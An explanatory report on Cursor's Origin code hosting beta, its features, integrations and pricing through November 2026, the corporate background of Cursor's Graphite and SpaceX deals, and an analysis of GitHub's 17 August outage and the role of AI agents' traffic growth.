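# Cursor's Origin code hosting service and its challenge to GitHub

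## What is a code hosting service, and who are Cursor and GitHub?

Origin is a code hosting service, which software teams use to store their source code online, review each other's changes and combine them. Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, released it as an early beta on 17 August 2026. Origin's main competitor is GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. *Cursor launches Origin code hosting service to compete with GitHub* (Deutscher, 2026) calls GitHub the most popular code hosting platform. On the day of the release, GitHub had a global outage that lasted more than seven hours.

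Both services store code with Git, a free program that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, developed to track changes to files. Git is separate from GitHub, though newcomers often confuse the two. The distinction matters for Origin's prospects because a team can copy its Git history to another host with a few commands, but those commands don't copy most of what the old host had added on top of Git.

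### One change, from clone to merge

Suppose a team runs an online shop, and one of its automatic tests keeps failing because it waits only five seconds for a slow payment server. A developer wants the test to wait ten seconds. Making the edit takes only a moment, and the remaining steps are procedure.

The shop's code is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and their recorded history. The developer starts by cloning it, which copies the whole repository, including every earlier version, to their laptop. In older systems such as Subversion, one central server held the history, and developers had only the files they had checked out. Git's *About Version Control* points out that if that server went down, nobody could save a versioned change until it came back, and a corrupted disk without backups could destroy the project's entire history. With Git, every clone is also a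 full backup. In this first step, the code host only supplies an address to clone from and checks that the developer has permission to read the code.

A branch is a separate line of work that leaves the main version unchanged. GitHub's usage guide recommends short, descriptive branch names, such as "increase-test-timeout". In Git, a branch is only a name that points to a commit, so creating one is nearly instantaneous. The general term for such a name is a reference.

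The developer edits the file and commits the result. A commit records one change, but Git stores it as a snapshot of all the project's files at that moment, along with the author's name, a message and a pointer to the previous commit. If a file has not changed, Git links to the copy it already has. According to Git's documentation, the program names each item it stores with a hash, a string of 40 characters computed from the item's contents. Changing one letter in a file changes its hash, which is how Git detects damage. Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so a change anywhere in the history would also change the hash of the latest commit.

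All of this happens on the developer's laptop and needs no internet connection. The code host has no record of it until the developer pushes.

Pushing sends the new commits to the host's copy of the repository and requests that a reference be created or moved there, so that "increase-test-timeout" on the server points to the latest one. This publishes the work, because colleagues find commits through named references. Git handles the transfer, while the host checks whether the person may write to the branch, stores the data durably and displays it on a web page.

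To propose adding the change to the shop's main code, the developer opens a pull request on the host, which is a request to merge one branch into another. The pull request has its own page with a summary, the changed lines and a discussion. Pull requests are a feature of the host more than of Git. The host stores the discussion in its own database rather than in the repository, so cloning the repository doesn't copy it.

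Opening the pull request can also start continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. GitHub's built-in CI service is called Actions. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, Actions can start whenever someone pushes code, and it runs the tests either on GitHub's virtual machines or on machines the customer provides. The results appear in the pull request, where the team can see whether ten seconds was enough.

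A colleague reviews the change and comments on the edited line, asking whether eight seconds would be enough. The developer tries it, commits and pushes again, and the pull request updates automatically. Many teams set the host to block a merge until a second person, or someone from a particular group, has approved the change. Git itself doesn't include review approvals, so the rule applies only while the host enforces it.

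After approval, someone presses the merge button. The host uses Git to combine the branch with any other changes made to the main branch in the meantime, then updates the main branch to point to the result. If another developer has edited the same line, Git cannot combine the two versions automatically, and a person has to resolve the conflict first. The developer deletes the branch after the merge. Its commits remain in the main history, and the host keeps the discussion.

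When a host fails, developers can still commit, branch and read old versions on their own machines. They can also push to a different server, because Git lets one project have several remote copies. But they cannot use the failed host's pull requests, and any checks and merges that depend on it have to wait. These steps make up most of the working process for a team that releases software many times a day.

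### Coding agents as users of a repository

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and opens pull requests with little supervision. Cursor offers local agents, which run on the developer's own computer, and cloud agents, which run on a remote machine in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems. According to Deutscher, the practical difference is that a cloud agent can keep working on a long task after the developer switches off their computer.

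An agent takes the same steps as the developer in the shop example, but its pattern of use is different. A person typically clones a repository once and keeps that copy for months, downloading only what is new. A cloud agent often starts on a fresh virtual machine and must clone the code before it can begin work. A person working alone also tends to have one or two branches in progress, whereas a developer using agents can start twenty of them on twenty tasks in one morning. If each agent pushes three times, the host has to serve up to twenty clones, sixty pushes and twenty pull requests, and the CI system may have sixty test runs to do. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the load on a code host can now grow without a matching increase in the number of people who use it.

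The twenty pull requests still need reviewers. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, made this point in December 2025 when explaining why the company was buying a code review business. He said writing code had become much faster, but for most teams "reviewing code looks the same as it did three years ago", as Nolan reported in *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* (2025). Truell had a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds, at least for any team that requires a human to approve every change.

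### GitHub

GitHub started in 2008, and Microsoft now owns it. GitHub describes its product as a platform to store and share code and to work on it with others. It also offers pull requests, rules that protect important branches, and Actions for testing. GitLab is the other established code hosting service.

GitHub also sells an AI coding assistant, Copilot. Sacra's investor research report *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* credits Copilot with pioneering AI autocomplete in code editors in 2021, the year before Cursor's founding, and puts its annual recurring revenue at $400 million in November 2024. The two companies were therefore competing over the developer's editor long before Origin. Cursor customers who kept their code on GitHub still used, and in some cases paid for, a competitor's service for everything that happened after they pushed their code.

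### Cursor, from editor to SpaceX subsidiary

Cursor is a code editor, the program in which developers write code. The company that makes it is also commonly called Cursor, though its legal name is Anysphere. Four graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company in 2022 and launched the editor in 2023. Early versions suggested the next few lines as the developer typed, and later versions added agents that take on whole tasks. Many of its AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, came from other companies, and Cursor supplemented them with its own.

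Cursor grew quickly. In November 2025 it raised $2.3 billion, at a valuation Nolan gives as $29.3 billion, and said its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. By June 2026, annualized revenue from business customers alone was about $2.6 billion, according to company data that Reuters reported and Nordqvist (2026) cites in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

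On 19 December 2025 Cursor announced that it was buying Graphite, a startup whose tools help teams review and merge code. The companies did not disclose the price but said Cursor would pay in a mix of cash and equity. Merrill Lutsky, Graphite's co-founder and chief executive, said the companies had signed a definitive agreement and expected to close the deal within weeks. Graphite was to remain a separate product under its own name.

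Graphite specialised in stacked pull requests. Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards. That takes a new table in the database, server code that uses the table, and a button that calls the server code. One large pull request with all three would be tedious to review. With three small ones, done in the ordinary way, the developer would have to wait for approval of each before starting the next. With stacking, the second branch starts from the first instead of from the main code, and the third starts from the second. The developer can keep working, and reviewers see only the lines that each pull request adds. But if a reviewer wants the database table changed, the later branches have to be moved onto the corrected version, which is fiddly by hand. Graphite's software did this automatically.

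The company also sold a merge queue, which lines up approved changes and tests them together before merging them, and an AI reviewer. The reviewer looked for security flaws and features that did not work as intended. It could also spot working code that used more hardware than it needed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor acquires AI code review startup Graphite* (2025). It is unclear how many people used these products. Nolan reports an earlier company figure of tens of thousands of engineers at more than 500 firms, including Shopify and Snowflake. Lutsky (2025) wrote of hundreds of thousands in *Building the future of software development with Cursor*.

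Lutsky's announcement also gave the deal's goal as a single platform where people and agents would create, review and merge code together. After the purchase, Cursor had products for writing and reviewing code but none for hosting it, because Graphite's tools worked on code that customers kept on GitHub. Origin adds the hosting. GitHub put its own stacked pull requests into public preview on 30 July 2026, less than three weeks before Origin appeared. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) stresses that existing reviews, checks and merge rules work with them unchanged. Teams that wanted only stacking from Graphite now had less reason to look beyond GitHub.

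By then Cursor was itself being acquired. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had entered the AI business in February 2026 by acquiring xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In April SpaceX announced an agreement under which it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The two companies also agreed to train models together. Cursor had said that a shortage of computing power was holding back its own models, and SpaceX had large clusters of AI chips.

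SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, days after its stock market debut. The deal closed on 14 August, according to SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Nordqvist summarizes. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) also gives that date, citing a regulatory filing. SpaceX paid in shares, apart from small cash sums in place of fractional shares. Anysphere's shareholders received the right to about 389 million SpaceX shares and holders of vested stock units to about 1.8 million more, together roughly 3% of the shares SpaceX had outstanding in late July. The $60 billion is the value the parties agreed for all of Anysphere's equity, including employees' unvested options and stock units. Nordqvist calculates that this is about 23 times the June revenue figure, a price that makes sense only if Cursor keeps growing fast.

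SpaceX had told investors in its prospectus that AI coding produces structured information and quick feedback that can help train models, and that Cursor's place in developers' daily work could supply context-rich data. It also wanted Cursor to help it reach business customers for its own AI services. GitHub and Origin each belong to a much larger company with its own AI products to sell, which may matter to customers choosing between them. When the deal closed, neither SpaceX nor Cursor had said whether Cursor would keep offering the same access to models from SpaceX's competitors.

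Some coverage of Origin, including Deutscher's article and Techzine's *Cursor challenges GitHub with its own code hosting service*, dates the sale to June, the month of the binding agreement, but the merger took effect on a Friday in August. Cursor released Origin the following Monday.

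## What did Cursor release on 17 August, and what has it added since?

Cursor announced Origin in June 2026 at Compile in San Francisco, the company's first conference according to Cursor's *Compile on the Road* (2026). Tomas Reimers, a Graphite co-founder who joined Cursor when it acquired Graphite, presented it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Reimers described a Git platform for people and AI agents, with a new architecture on top of cloud providers' services. The team had tested it by simulating thousands of agents reading from and writing to one repository at once. Origin would also resolve merge conflicts, fix failed CI tests and deal with review comments. Cursor and a few partners were already using it. Everyone else could join a waitlist for an autumn release, according to Cursor's 16 June post, as reproduced in Times of AI's *Cursor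 Origin vs GitHub*.

Cursor released the early beta on 17 August, several weeks ahead of that schedule and with fewer features. Its launch note, *Origin Code Hosting*, lists repositories, pull requests, code browsing and syncing with GitHub, and says "agent-native features" would follow soon. Customers could ask Cursor's existing agents to change code in a repository or push a branch. But the list did not include automatic conflict resolution or test repair, so the August product was mostly a conventional code host.

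### Who could use the beta

Cursor offered the beta on all paid plans. In September, its help page, *Origin*, listed these as Pro, Teams and Enterprise and excluded free plans. Cursor opened access in stages, so some paying customers had to wait.

Enterprise customers got Origin by default unless an administrator opted out. Any member of a team can switch Origin on without an administrator's approval, though an administrator can turn it off at any time. Teams on an older privacy setting have to change that setting before they can use Origin.

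The August edition of Cursor's *Origin API* reference adds that a repository's owner needs an eligible plan for anyone to push to it, but not for anyone to clone or pull from it. A customer who stops paying can therefore still copy the code out.

### From an empty codebase to a merged change

Suppose the team behind the online shop wants to try Origin. Someone opens the Codebase page on Cursor's website and claims a codebase name, which becomes part of the address of every repository the team creates there. The team can't change the name during the beta.

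An administrator can then create repositories and let other members do the same. A team repository is either internal, visible to everyone with access to the team's codebase, or private, visible only to people with specific permission, according to Cursor's *Create an Origin repository*. Repositories under a personal account are always private, and the owner invites collaborators one at a time.

The developer next installs Origin's command-line tool and signs in through a browser. According to Cursor's *Install the CLI*, signing in also gives Git its credentials, so the usual push and pull commands work without further setup. Moving an existing project then takes two Git commands, one to give the local repository Origin's address and one to push the main branch with its history.

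From here, changing the payment test's timeout takes the same steps as on GitHub. The developer can open the pull request on the website or from the command line. Cursor's *Pull requests* help page describes four tabs, for activity, commits, test results and changed files. Origin also shows any merge conflicts the developer must resolve before merging.

A team can also restrict who does what. Cursor's command reference of 26 November, *Commands*, lists roles for reading, writing and administering a repository, which an administrator can give to individuals, groups or outside collaborators. Branch rules are grouped into sets, and a set might require an approving review before anything merges into the main branch and list the people who may bypass that requirement. A team can run a set in a trial mode before enforcing it. It can also apply rules when someone pushes, which blocks unwanted changes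 before they reach the repository.

### Repositories on Origin and repositories synced from GitHub

In this example, Origin hosts the shop's repository and is its source of truth, meaning the copy on Origin counts as correct when copies differ. When the developer pushes the ten-second timeout, the commit goes to Origin without passing through GitHub, and the pull request exists only on Origin. If the team still has an old copy of the repository on GitHub, that copy keeps the five-second timeout until someone updates it separately.

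A team can also keep its code on GitHub and sync it to Origin. An administrator of the GitHub repository connects Cursor's GitHub app, selects the repository and starts the sync. Origin copies the Git history, branches, tags and pull requests, and keeps its copy up to date. GitHub remains the source of truth. Developers can clone from and push to Origin's address, but pushes go through to GitHub, and Origin's copy changes only after GitHub has accepted the new commits.

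Comments sync both ways between Cursor and GitHub. If a reviewer working in Cursor asks whether eight seconds would be enough, the comment appears on GitHub. A colleague who has never opened Cursor can reply there, and the reply reaches Cursor within seconds. The reviewer can also merge the pull request from Cursor, although the merge changes the main branch on GitHub.

GitHub Issues, where teams record bugs and requests, do not sync, and neither do Actions workflows or the passwords and keys those workflows use. Syncing lets a team use Cursor's code browser, search and cloud agents on its existing history. Cursor's *Mirror a GitHub repository* advises against syncing for teams that want only automated review comments.

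Teams can also push the same commits to both hosts at once, because Git allows one remote name to have several push addresses. Cursor's *Clone, Push & Pull* suggests this for customers who are still evaluating Origin. Pull requests and comments, however, stay on the host where the team created them.

A team leaving GitHub can use a setting called "Detach from GitHub". It stops the sync, so pushes no longer go to GitHub, and turns Origin's copy into a normal Origin-hosted repository. The GitHub repository stays as it was. The command reference describes the separation as permanent. All the shop's developers have to switch at the same time, because if half of them kept pushing to GitHub, the team would have two different versions of the shop's code.

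By late November the command-line tool could help with that move by comparing a repository's settings on GitHub and Origin and by importing GitHub's branch rules and labels. Cursor also mentions "outbound" mirrors, where Origin owns the repository and GitHub presumably receives the copy. These would suit a team that wants to switch gradually, but the published mirror commands only create, check, refresh or detach mirrors of GitHub repositories.

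### What a synced repository offers when GitHub is down

GitHub had an outage on the day Origin was released. Under the setup Cursor documented in August, a synced repository would have helped mainly with reading code during the outage. Origin keeps its own copy, so a developer could have browsed and searched the shop's code, and probably cloned it.

The August edition of Cursor's *Mirror a GitHub repository* describes pushes as passing through to GitHub and gives no other route, so pushing would almost certainly have failed during the outage. So would commenting and merging, since a comment has to post to GitHub and a merge has to change GitHub's main branch. CI for synced repositories also stayed on GitHub, according to the August edition of Cursor's *Settings*. A team could not have synced a repository for the first time during the outage, because the initial copy has to come from GitHub.

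The team could have worked around this by creating a new Origin-hosted repository and pushing a developer's local clone to it. Detaching the synced copy might also have worked, but Cursor doesn't document whether that is possible while GitHub is unreachable. Either way, the team would have had two versions to reconcile once GitHub recovered.

Cursor later added a less drastic option, described in its documentation of 26 November. The developer starts a branch's name with "origin/", as in "origin/increase-test-timeout", and runs the command `origin push local`. Origin stores the branch in its own copy of the repository, where colleagues can fetch it. It never sends these branches to GitHub, and it ignores any GitHub branch with the same prefix, so a later sync cannot overwrite the work.

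Origin rejects every other branch name on this route, including the main branch, so the team can exchange changes but cannot merge them into the shop's main code. The team also cannot open a GitHub pull request from a branch pushed this way. After the outage, the developer has to push the commits to GitHub under an ordinary branch name. The feature works only on repositories where Cursor has enabled it. Cursor says cloning during an outage "may still work", but Git LFS, an extension for storing large files, has no fallback.

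For a team that relies on GitHub, a synced repository is a readable backup and a place to put unfinished work. To keep merging during a GitHub outage, the team needs to host the repository on Origin and use CI that doesn't depend on GitHub.

### Testing and deployment

At launch, Origin relied on three outside companies for CI and deployment. One of them, Vercel, hosts websites. Once a team connects it, Vercel builds a preview of the site for every pull request and puts the new version into production when the pull request merges. The shop's team could click the new gift card button in a preview before any customer saw it.

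Depot and Buildkite run tests. Both accept existing GitHub Actions workflows, the files that set out which tests to run and when, and Buildkite also runs pipelines in its own format. This compatibility matters a good deal for Origin's prospects because a large company may have hundreds of these files and not want to rewrite them. Depot's chief executive, Galbraith (2026), promised customers in *Depot CI is now available in Origin* that their existing workflows would keep working, but the company's instructions include more caveats.

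Depot's instructions, *Origin*, start with a command that copies the workflow files from GitHub's folder to a Depot folder and makes small compatibility fixes. A second command brings over passwords and keys. It prepares a temporary branch containing a one-time import job, and the team has five minutes to push that branch. Merging the new folder into the main branch activates the workflows.

This should be enough for a file that only runs the shop's payment test. Problems arise when a workflow depends on GitHub features that Origin lacks. For example, Origin has no equivalent of GitHub's release pages, where users can download finished versions of a program, so a step that publishes a release fails. Depot suggests running that step from GitHub or publishing the release somewhere else.

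Depot also warns of a less visible failure, "silent degradation", where a workflow appears to succeed but the result never arrives. For example, the security scanner Trivy can send GitHub a list of the outside software a project uses. In an Origin-hosted repository, Trivy still sends the list to GitHub, but with an access token for Origin, so GitHub rejects it and the workflow carries on. The team could go on believing that GitHub was tracking its dependencies. Depot's migration command looks for such problems and suggests workarounds, but it doesn't stop the migration when it finds them.

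In August, Cursor limited Depot and Buildkite to Origin-hosted repositories. By 24 November, Depot could also test synced repositories if the customer connected Depot to GitHub. For these, GitHub still sends the signal that starts each test run, and the results appear on GitHub.

### Additions from August to November

On 27 August, ten days after the launch, Cursor began letting users start a cloud agent without connecting a repository, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026). Until then, an agent needed a connection to GitHub or another outside host, which sent new projects to Cursor's competitors. Now a user can describe a program to an agent and, once satisfied with the result, click a button to save it to a new Origin repository. Hosting a project that has never been on GitHub is much easier than persuading a team to move one.

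Other CI companies soon added support for Origin. CircleCI (2026) announced its support on 1 September and told customers their existing configuration files would work unchanged. RWX, a smaller CI company, also connected its service and said teams were increasingly looking for a more reliable place to keep their code. RWX sells to those teams, so its claim is weak evidence of a wider trend.

On 13 October Cursor announced a marketplace with more than 20 apps. An app here is a connection to another company's tool. Cursor's announcement, which Releasebot's *Cursor Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, names 21:

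| Purpose | Apps |
|---|---|
| CI | Buildkite, CircleCI, CloudBees, Depot, EngFlow, Namespace, RWX |
| Deployment | Cloudflare, Netlify, Render, Spacelift, Vercel |
| Security | Artemis Security, Semgrep, Socket Security, Upwind |
| Code review | CodeRabbit, Greptile, Tenki |
| Monitoring | Sentry |
| Project management | Linear |

Origin therefore had good CI coverage within two months of launch, but it offered fewer options for teams that track their work in something other than Linear.

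Cursor opened the marketplace to public submissions on the same day. A developer first builds an app that only their own codebase can use, then makes it public and submits it with a video showing installation, removal and the main functions. Cursor reviews each submission before listing it.

These apps work through Origin's API, the interface that lets other programs read and change what Origin stores. A customer's administrator decides which repositories an app can reach and what it may do there. Origin notifies the app of events such as a new pull request, and the app can send back test results, comments or reviews. Under the August rules, though, apps could only read the code and basic details of most synced repositories.

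The API also limits usage. In August, Cursor gave each user's key 600 points a minute. Most reads used one point and a merge used ten, so a script with one key could merge at most 60 pull requests a minute. An installed app had 3,000 points, enough for 300 merges. A large group of agents sharing a key might reach these limits, but one person rarely would.

On 5 November, Cursor added support for a different kind of app, small web programs for a company's own staff, such as a dashboard or a desk-booking tool. A user asks a cloud agent to build one, and the agent writes the code, sets up a database if necessary, adds a login and arranges hosting. Cursor then runs security checks, such as looking for passwords left in the files. It publishes the app at a link once the checks pass and the user confirms.

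Cursor can publish these apps from repositories on either Origin or GitHub, so the feature gives nobody a reason to switch hosts. But together with the August change, it lets someone build a program, store its code and put it online without leaving Cursor.

### Status and price in late November

On 26 November, more than three months after the launch, Cursor still described Origin as an early beta. Origin's command-line tool could now merge a pull request automatically once it met the team's requirements, according to Cursor's *Pull request commands*. The tool also handled stacked pull requests, Graphite's speciality.

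In the gift card example, merging the top pull request, which adds the button, also merges the two below it, for the database table and the server code. All three enter the main branch as a single commit. If any of them is blocked, Origin merges none of them. If a reviewer asks for changes to the database table, the developer has to run a command to move the later branches onto the corrected version.

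The tool can also print the log of an "Origin CI" job. The name may refer to a Cursor testing service, which would compete with seven of the companies in its marketplace, or it may be a label for tests that report to Origin.

Origin no longer comes with every paid Cursor plan. On 23 November, Cursor's *Pricing* listed code hosting in the Premium plan, which costs $30 a month before tax, and in all higher plans, but not in the free plan or the $8 Plus plan. Customers on older paid plans kept their access.

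These are joint subscriptions to Cursor, Grok and the social network X. Premium includes cloud agents, an allowance for Grok models and fewer advertisements on X. Customers can still use other companies' models in Cursor, but they pay for them separately at list price, so Grok is now the cheaper choice for anyone who has already paid for Premium. When their deal closed in August, SpaceX and Cursor left open whether Cursor would keep offering competing models, and these terms partly settle that question.

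Origin also still lacked some basic GitHub features. Cursor's feature list doesn't include an issue tracker, so teams have to use Linear or keep their issues elsewhere. Every repository must be internal or private, so Origin has no equivalent of GitHub's public repositories, which anyone can read.

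## Why did GitHub fail on the same day, and were AI agents the cause?

GitHub failed on 17 August because its traffic reached a new peak and one part of its network did not expand to handle the load. Automatic retries then worsened and prolonged the overload. AI agents probably produced much of the growth that led to the peak, but GitHub's accounts of the outage do not mention them, and its move to new data centres may also have contributed.

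### How the overload spread

GitHub posted its most detailed analysis on its status page, and Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces it. The failure started in a data centre called Central US. GitHub's website runs on many separate programs, called services, which constantly send requests to one another. GitHub manages this traffic with service mesh software called Istio. Istio runs a small helper program, called a sidecar, beside each copy of a service, and that copy's requests pass through the sidecar.

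A sidecar has a concurrency limit, which is the number of requests it can handle at once. When demand rises, an autoscaling policy should start more copies of the service, each with its own sidecar. On 17 August a sidecar reached its limit but no extra copies started, because the policy measured the load on the service and not on the sidecar. This mistake is easy to overlook because a full sidecar holds requests back, so the service behind it may seem to have spare capacity.

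The overload then reached the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. Four load balancers in Central US reached their limit on network flows (roughly, open connections). A slow request keeps its connection open for longer, so delays elsewhere can push a load balancer to its limit even when the number of visitors hasn't increased.

That slowed the shared gateway path GitHub uses to authenticate requests, or check who sent them. Pull requests, issues, Actions, Copilot and the API all depend on that check, so they began failing together.

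At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed. The failure rate was about 50% for archive downloads (compressed copies of a whole repository) and for raw downloads of single files. Installation scripts often use both. Staff at many companies could not log in through their employer's single sign-on system. The failures also affected some large customers that pay GitHub to keep their data in a chosen region, because their Actions workflows used public components hosted on GitHub.com.

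Even so, most requests got through. If the shop's developer had opened the payment test's pull request at the worst moment, the page would have failed to load about one time in five, and reloading it would often have worked. The status updates in Pingoru's *GitHub incident* (2026) list Git operations, which include cloning and pushing, as degraded for about two and a half hours in total. Some pushes would therefore have succeeded during the outage, including some that Origin passed on to GitHub from synced repositories.

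GitHub announced a problem 12 minutes after the errors began, but didn't announce that it had found the faulty component until 16:36 UTC. Engineers moved some traffic from Central US to Northern Virginia. They then paused the load-balancing software on all four overloaded machines at once, and most services recovered immediately, presumably because requests went to machines that had spare capacity.

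*Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), a post on the system failures blog Surfing Complexity, expresses disappointment that GitHub's analysis leaves out how engineers found the cause. Authentication was failing, and an engineer would probably have first checked for unusual login traffic or a recent change to the login system, but there was no sign of either. The post also expresses doubt that a single sidecar could have started the failures, as GitHub's wording implies.

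### How retries made it worse

When a request fails, many programs send it again. This works well for a brief glitch, but it can keep an overloaded server from recovering.

Suppose a login server can answer 1,000 requests a second, but 1,100 new requests arrive each second. In the first second, 100 fail. If each failed request is retried a second later, the server then receives 1,200 requests, and 200 fail. By the tenth second it receives 2,000, of which only 1,100 are new. Even if new traffic then drops to 900 requests a second, which the server could normally handle, it needs another ten seconds to clear the retries.

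Now suppose a bug makes the program send ten requests after every failure. The first 100 failures produce 1,000 retries, and by the third second the server receives 12,100 requests. The retries alone are far more than the server can answer, so a drop in new traffic would no longer help, and someone has to block the retries.

Similarly, GitHub's own gateways retried failed requests too often and overloaded the internal load balancers. Separately, slow replies from one internal service triggered a previously unknown bug in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The editor began sending repeated requests to the Copilot Token Service, which issues the temporary credentials that Copilot needs. That service normally receives 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, but it received 70,000 to 100,000 during the outage.

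GitHub could not wait for millions of developers to update their editors, so it had to solve the problem on its own servers. It reduced the gateways' retries and had the load balancers refuse requests for Copilot tokens, then gradually let the requests back in. Scraping attacks, in which automated programs download material in bulk, also slowed the recovery by hitting GitHub's download servers.

GitHub said it would correct its autoscaling policies, check the limits on its other sidecars and fix the editor bug. It also promised better monitoring of load balancers and stronger safeguards for moving traffic between regions. Three days later, in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov added retry budgets, which cap the number of retries a service may send, and variable timeouts, which keep programs from all retrying at the same moment.

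These are sensible repairs for this failure. Surfing Complexity objects that engineers' time is limited, and that companies spend too much of it preventing the last incident and too little preparing for one they have never seen. GitHub's later incidents partly support this argument.

### How long the outage lasted

Published accounts give three durations, because they use different start and end points.

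| Duration | Period (UTC) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 h 42 min | 13:40 to 20:22 | First public notice until GitHub listed Issues as normal |
| 7 h 35 min | 13:40 to 21:15 | First public notice until GitHub closed the incident |
| 7 h 47 min | 13:28 to 21:15 | First errors until GitHub closed the incident |

The shortest figure comes from *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web. It leaves out the last part of the outage, when Copilot was still failing for some users. The longest figure is the best measure of the whole incident because it counts from when the errors began.

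GitHub says most services had recovered by 16:36, a little over three hours after the first errors, but Actions took until about 18:03 and the Copilot Token Service until 21:02. At 16:59 GitHub announced that it had dealt with the problems in seven services, including Git operations and pull requests. Half an hour later Git operations were degraded again, and the API had more problems shortly before 19:00.

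### Which came first, the outage or Origin?

Matt Palmer, who works at Cursor, joked online that the company had meant to release Origin earlier but GitHub was down. Constantin objects that the joke reverses the order of events. Drawing on reporting by Michael Nuñez of VentureBeat, Constantin says Cursor began releasing Origin on Monday morning and GitHub failed about three and a half hours later.

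The timing looks doubtful. GitHub's first notice appeared at 13:40 UTC. A launch three and a half hours earlier, at 10:10 UTC, would have been at an odd hour for Cursor, which is based in San Francisco, where it was 3:10 a.m.

A mix-up of time zones could explain it. If Cursor released Origin at 10:10 a.m. San Francisco time, someone comparing that directly with GitHub's first notice at 13:40 UTC would conclude that Origin came first by three and a half hours. But 10:10 a.m. in San Francisco was 17:10 UTC, so Origin would have come three and a half hours after the notice, and the order in Palmer's joke would be correct.

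This is only a possibility. Companies sometimes release software overnight, and Cursor opened access to Origin in stages, so the first customers may have had it before most people heard about it. Without a reliable timestamp for the release, it is unclear whether Origin's release or GitHub's failure came first.

There is no evidence that Origin's launch caused GitHub's outage, or the reverse. Cursor had announced Origin two months earlier, and companies usually set launch dates weeks ahead, as Nuñez pointed out. GitHub traced the outage to its own systems. Origin copies repositories from GitHub when customers sync them, so its release may have added a little traffic. But a beta with staged access is unlikely to have made a noticeable difference to a service of GitHub's size, and GitHub did not mention it in its analysis.

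### Did AI agents cause the traffic peak?

Fedorov blamed growth, saying that both this outage and an earlier one on 6 August were "capacity failures at their core" and that neither came from a change to code or configuration. The status-page analysis, however, names a misconfigured policy as the cause. *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), a post on the blog jmason.ie, points out the mismatch. In the news coverage, Campbell's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (2026) led with the growth, while ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* led with the policy.

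The two explanations are compatible if the policy had already been wrong for some time, because rising traffic could then have exposed the error on 17 August without anyone changing anything that day. But "capacity failure" understates the error, since spare servers would not have helped while the policy for bringing them into use was based on the wrong metric.

Activity on GitHub clearly grew. According to Fedorov, monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Developers and agents were merging about 130 million pull requests and creating about 24 million repositories a month. Completed Actions runs, apparently counted per day, rose from 15–30 million early in the year to about 115 million.

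Fedorov did not say in his August post who or what produced this growth, but in April he had attributed it directly to agentic development, which had accelerated since mid-December. GitHub had started work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, and by April it was planning for a thirtyfold increase.

The best evidence on agents came later, in GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). Its figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), show that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The September share amounted to 110 million pull requests, roughly six times the March number. GitHub said activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran in the cloud, but it did not credit any single factor.

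These figures imply about 108 million pull requests in March, 18 million of them from agents, and at most 275 million in September. By this rough estimate, agents account for a little over half of the increase. Pull requests that did not start with an agent also grew a good deal, by up to 80%, so agents explain only part of the growth even on GitHub's own numbers.

Pull requests are also an imperfect guide to traffic. Cloud agents clone and push so often that their share of the load could be larger than their share of pull requests, and the count may miss agents' work when a person opens the pull request. But much of GitHub's traffic comes from people reading pages, installation scripts downloading files and scrapers copying code, which could make agents' share of the load smaller. GitHub has not published a breakdown of the traffic that peaked on 17 August.

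Commit counts are even weaker evidence about agents, because they do not show who wrote the code. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, published in October, nevertheless presents a sixfold yearly rise in commits as proof that AI now writes most code. EconoTimes reports that, among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. This comparison is more suggestive, but it does not prove that agents caused the difference, because busy projects may simply be more likely to add such a file.

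GitHub's commit figures are also hard to reconcile. Its engineers reported 7.38 billion commits for September, two and a half times Fedorov's August figure. Octoverse reported 34.3 billion for the 12 months to the end of September. Even if every month from October to April had matched April's 1.4 billion and every month from May to August had reached 2.9 billion, the total including September would be 28.8 billion, 5.5 billion short of the Octoverse figure. GitHub probably counted commits in more than one way, so comparing the August and September figures could greatly exaggerate the growth between them.

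GitHub's move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, may also help to explain the peak. Azure carried 12% of GitHub's load in May and about 58% by 20 August, so the load on GitHub's Azure sites was growing much faster than its traffic overall. Central US is one of those sites, according to a later GitHub notice in Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026). A new peak there could partly reflect traffic that GitHub had moved from its older data centres. GitHub has not given this explanation, but it fits the published figures and would not require a sudden surge in agents' activity.

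Agents probably made the traffic peak come sooner by adding to GitHub's growth. The faulty policy and the retries turned that peak into an outage lasting most of a working day. With fewer agents, the weakness might have gone unnoticed for longer, but any large enough rise in traffic could have exposed it.

### August's other incidents

GitHub (2026) lists five incidents in its availability report for August. The longest began on 6 August and disrupted Actions for 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub was installing a routine update to the service that turns events, such as a push, into test jobs. The update itself was fine, but replacing the running copies of the service briefly reduced capacity, and the remaining copies could not handle the load.

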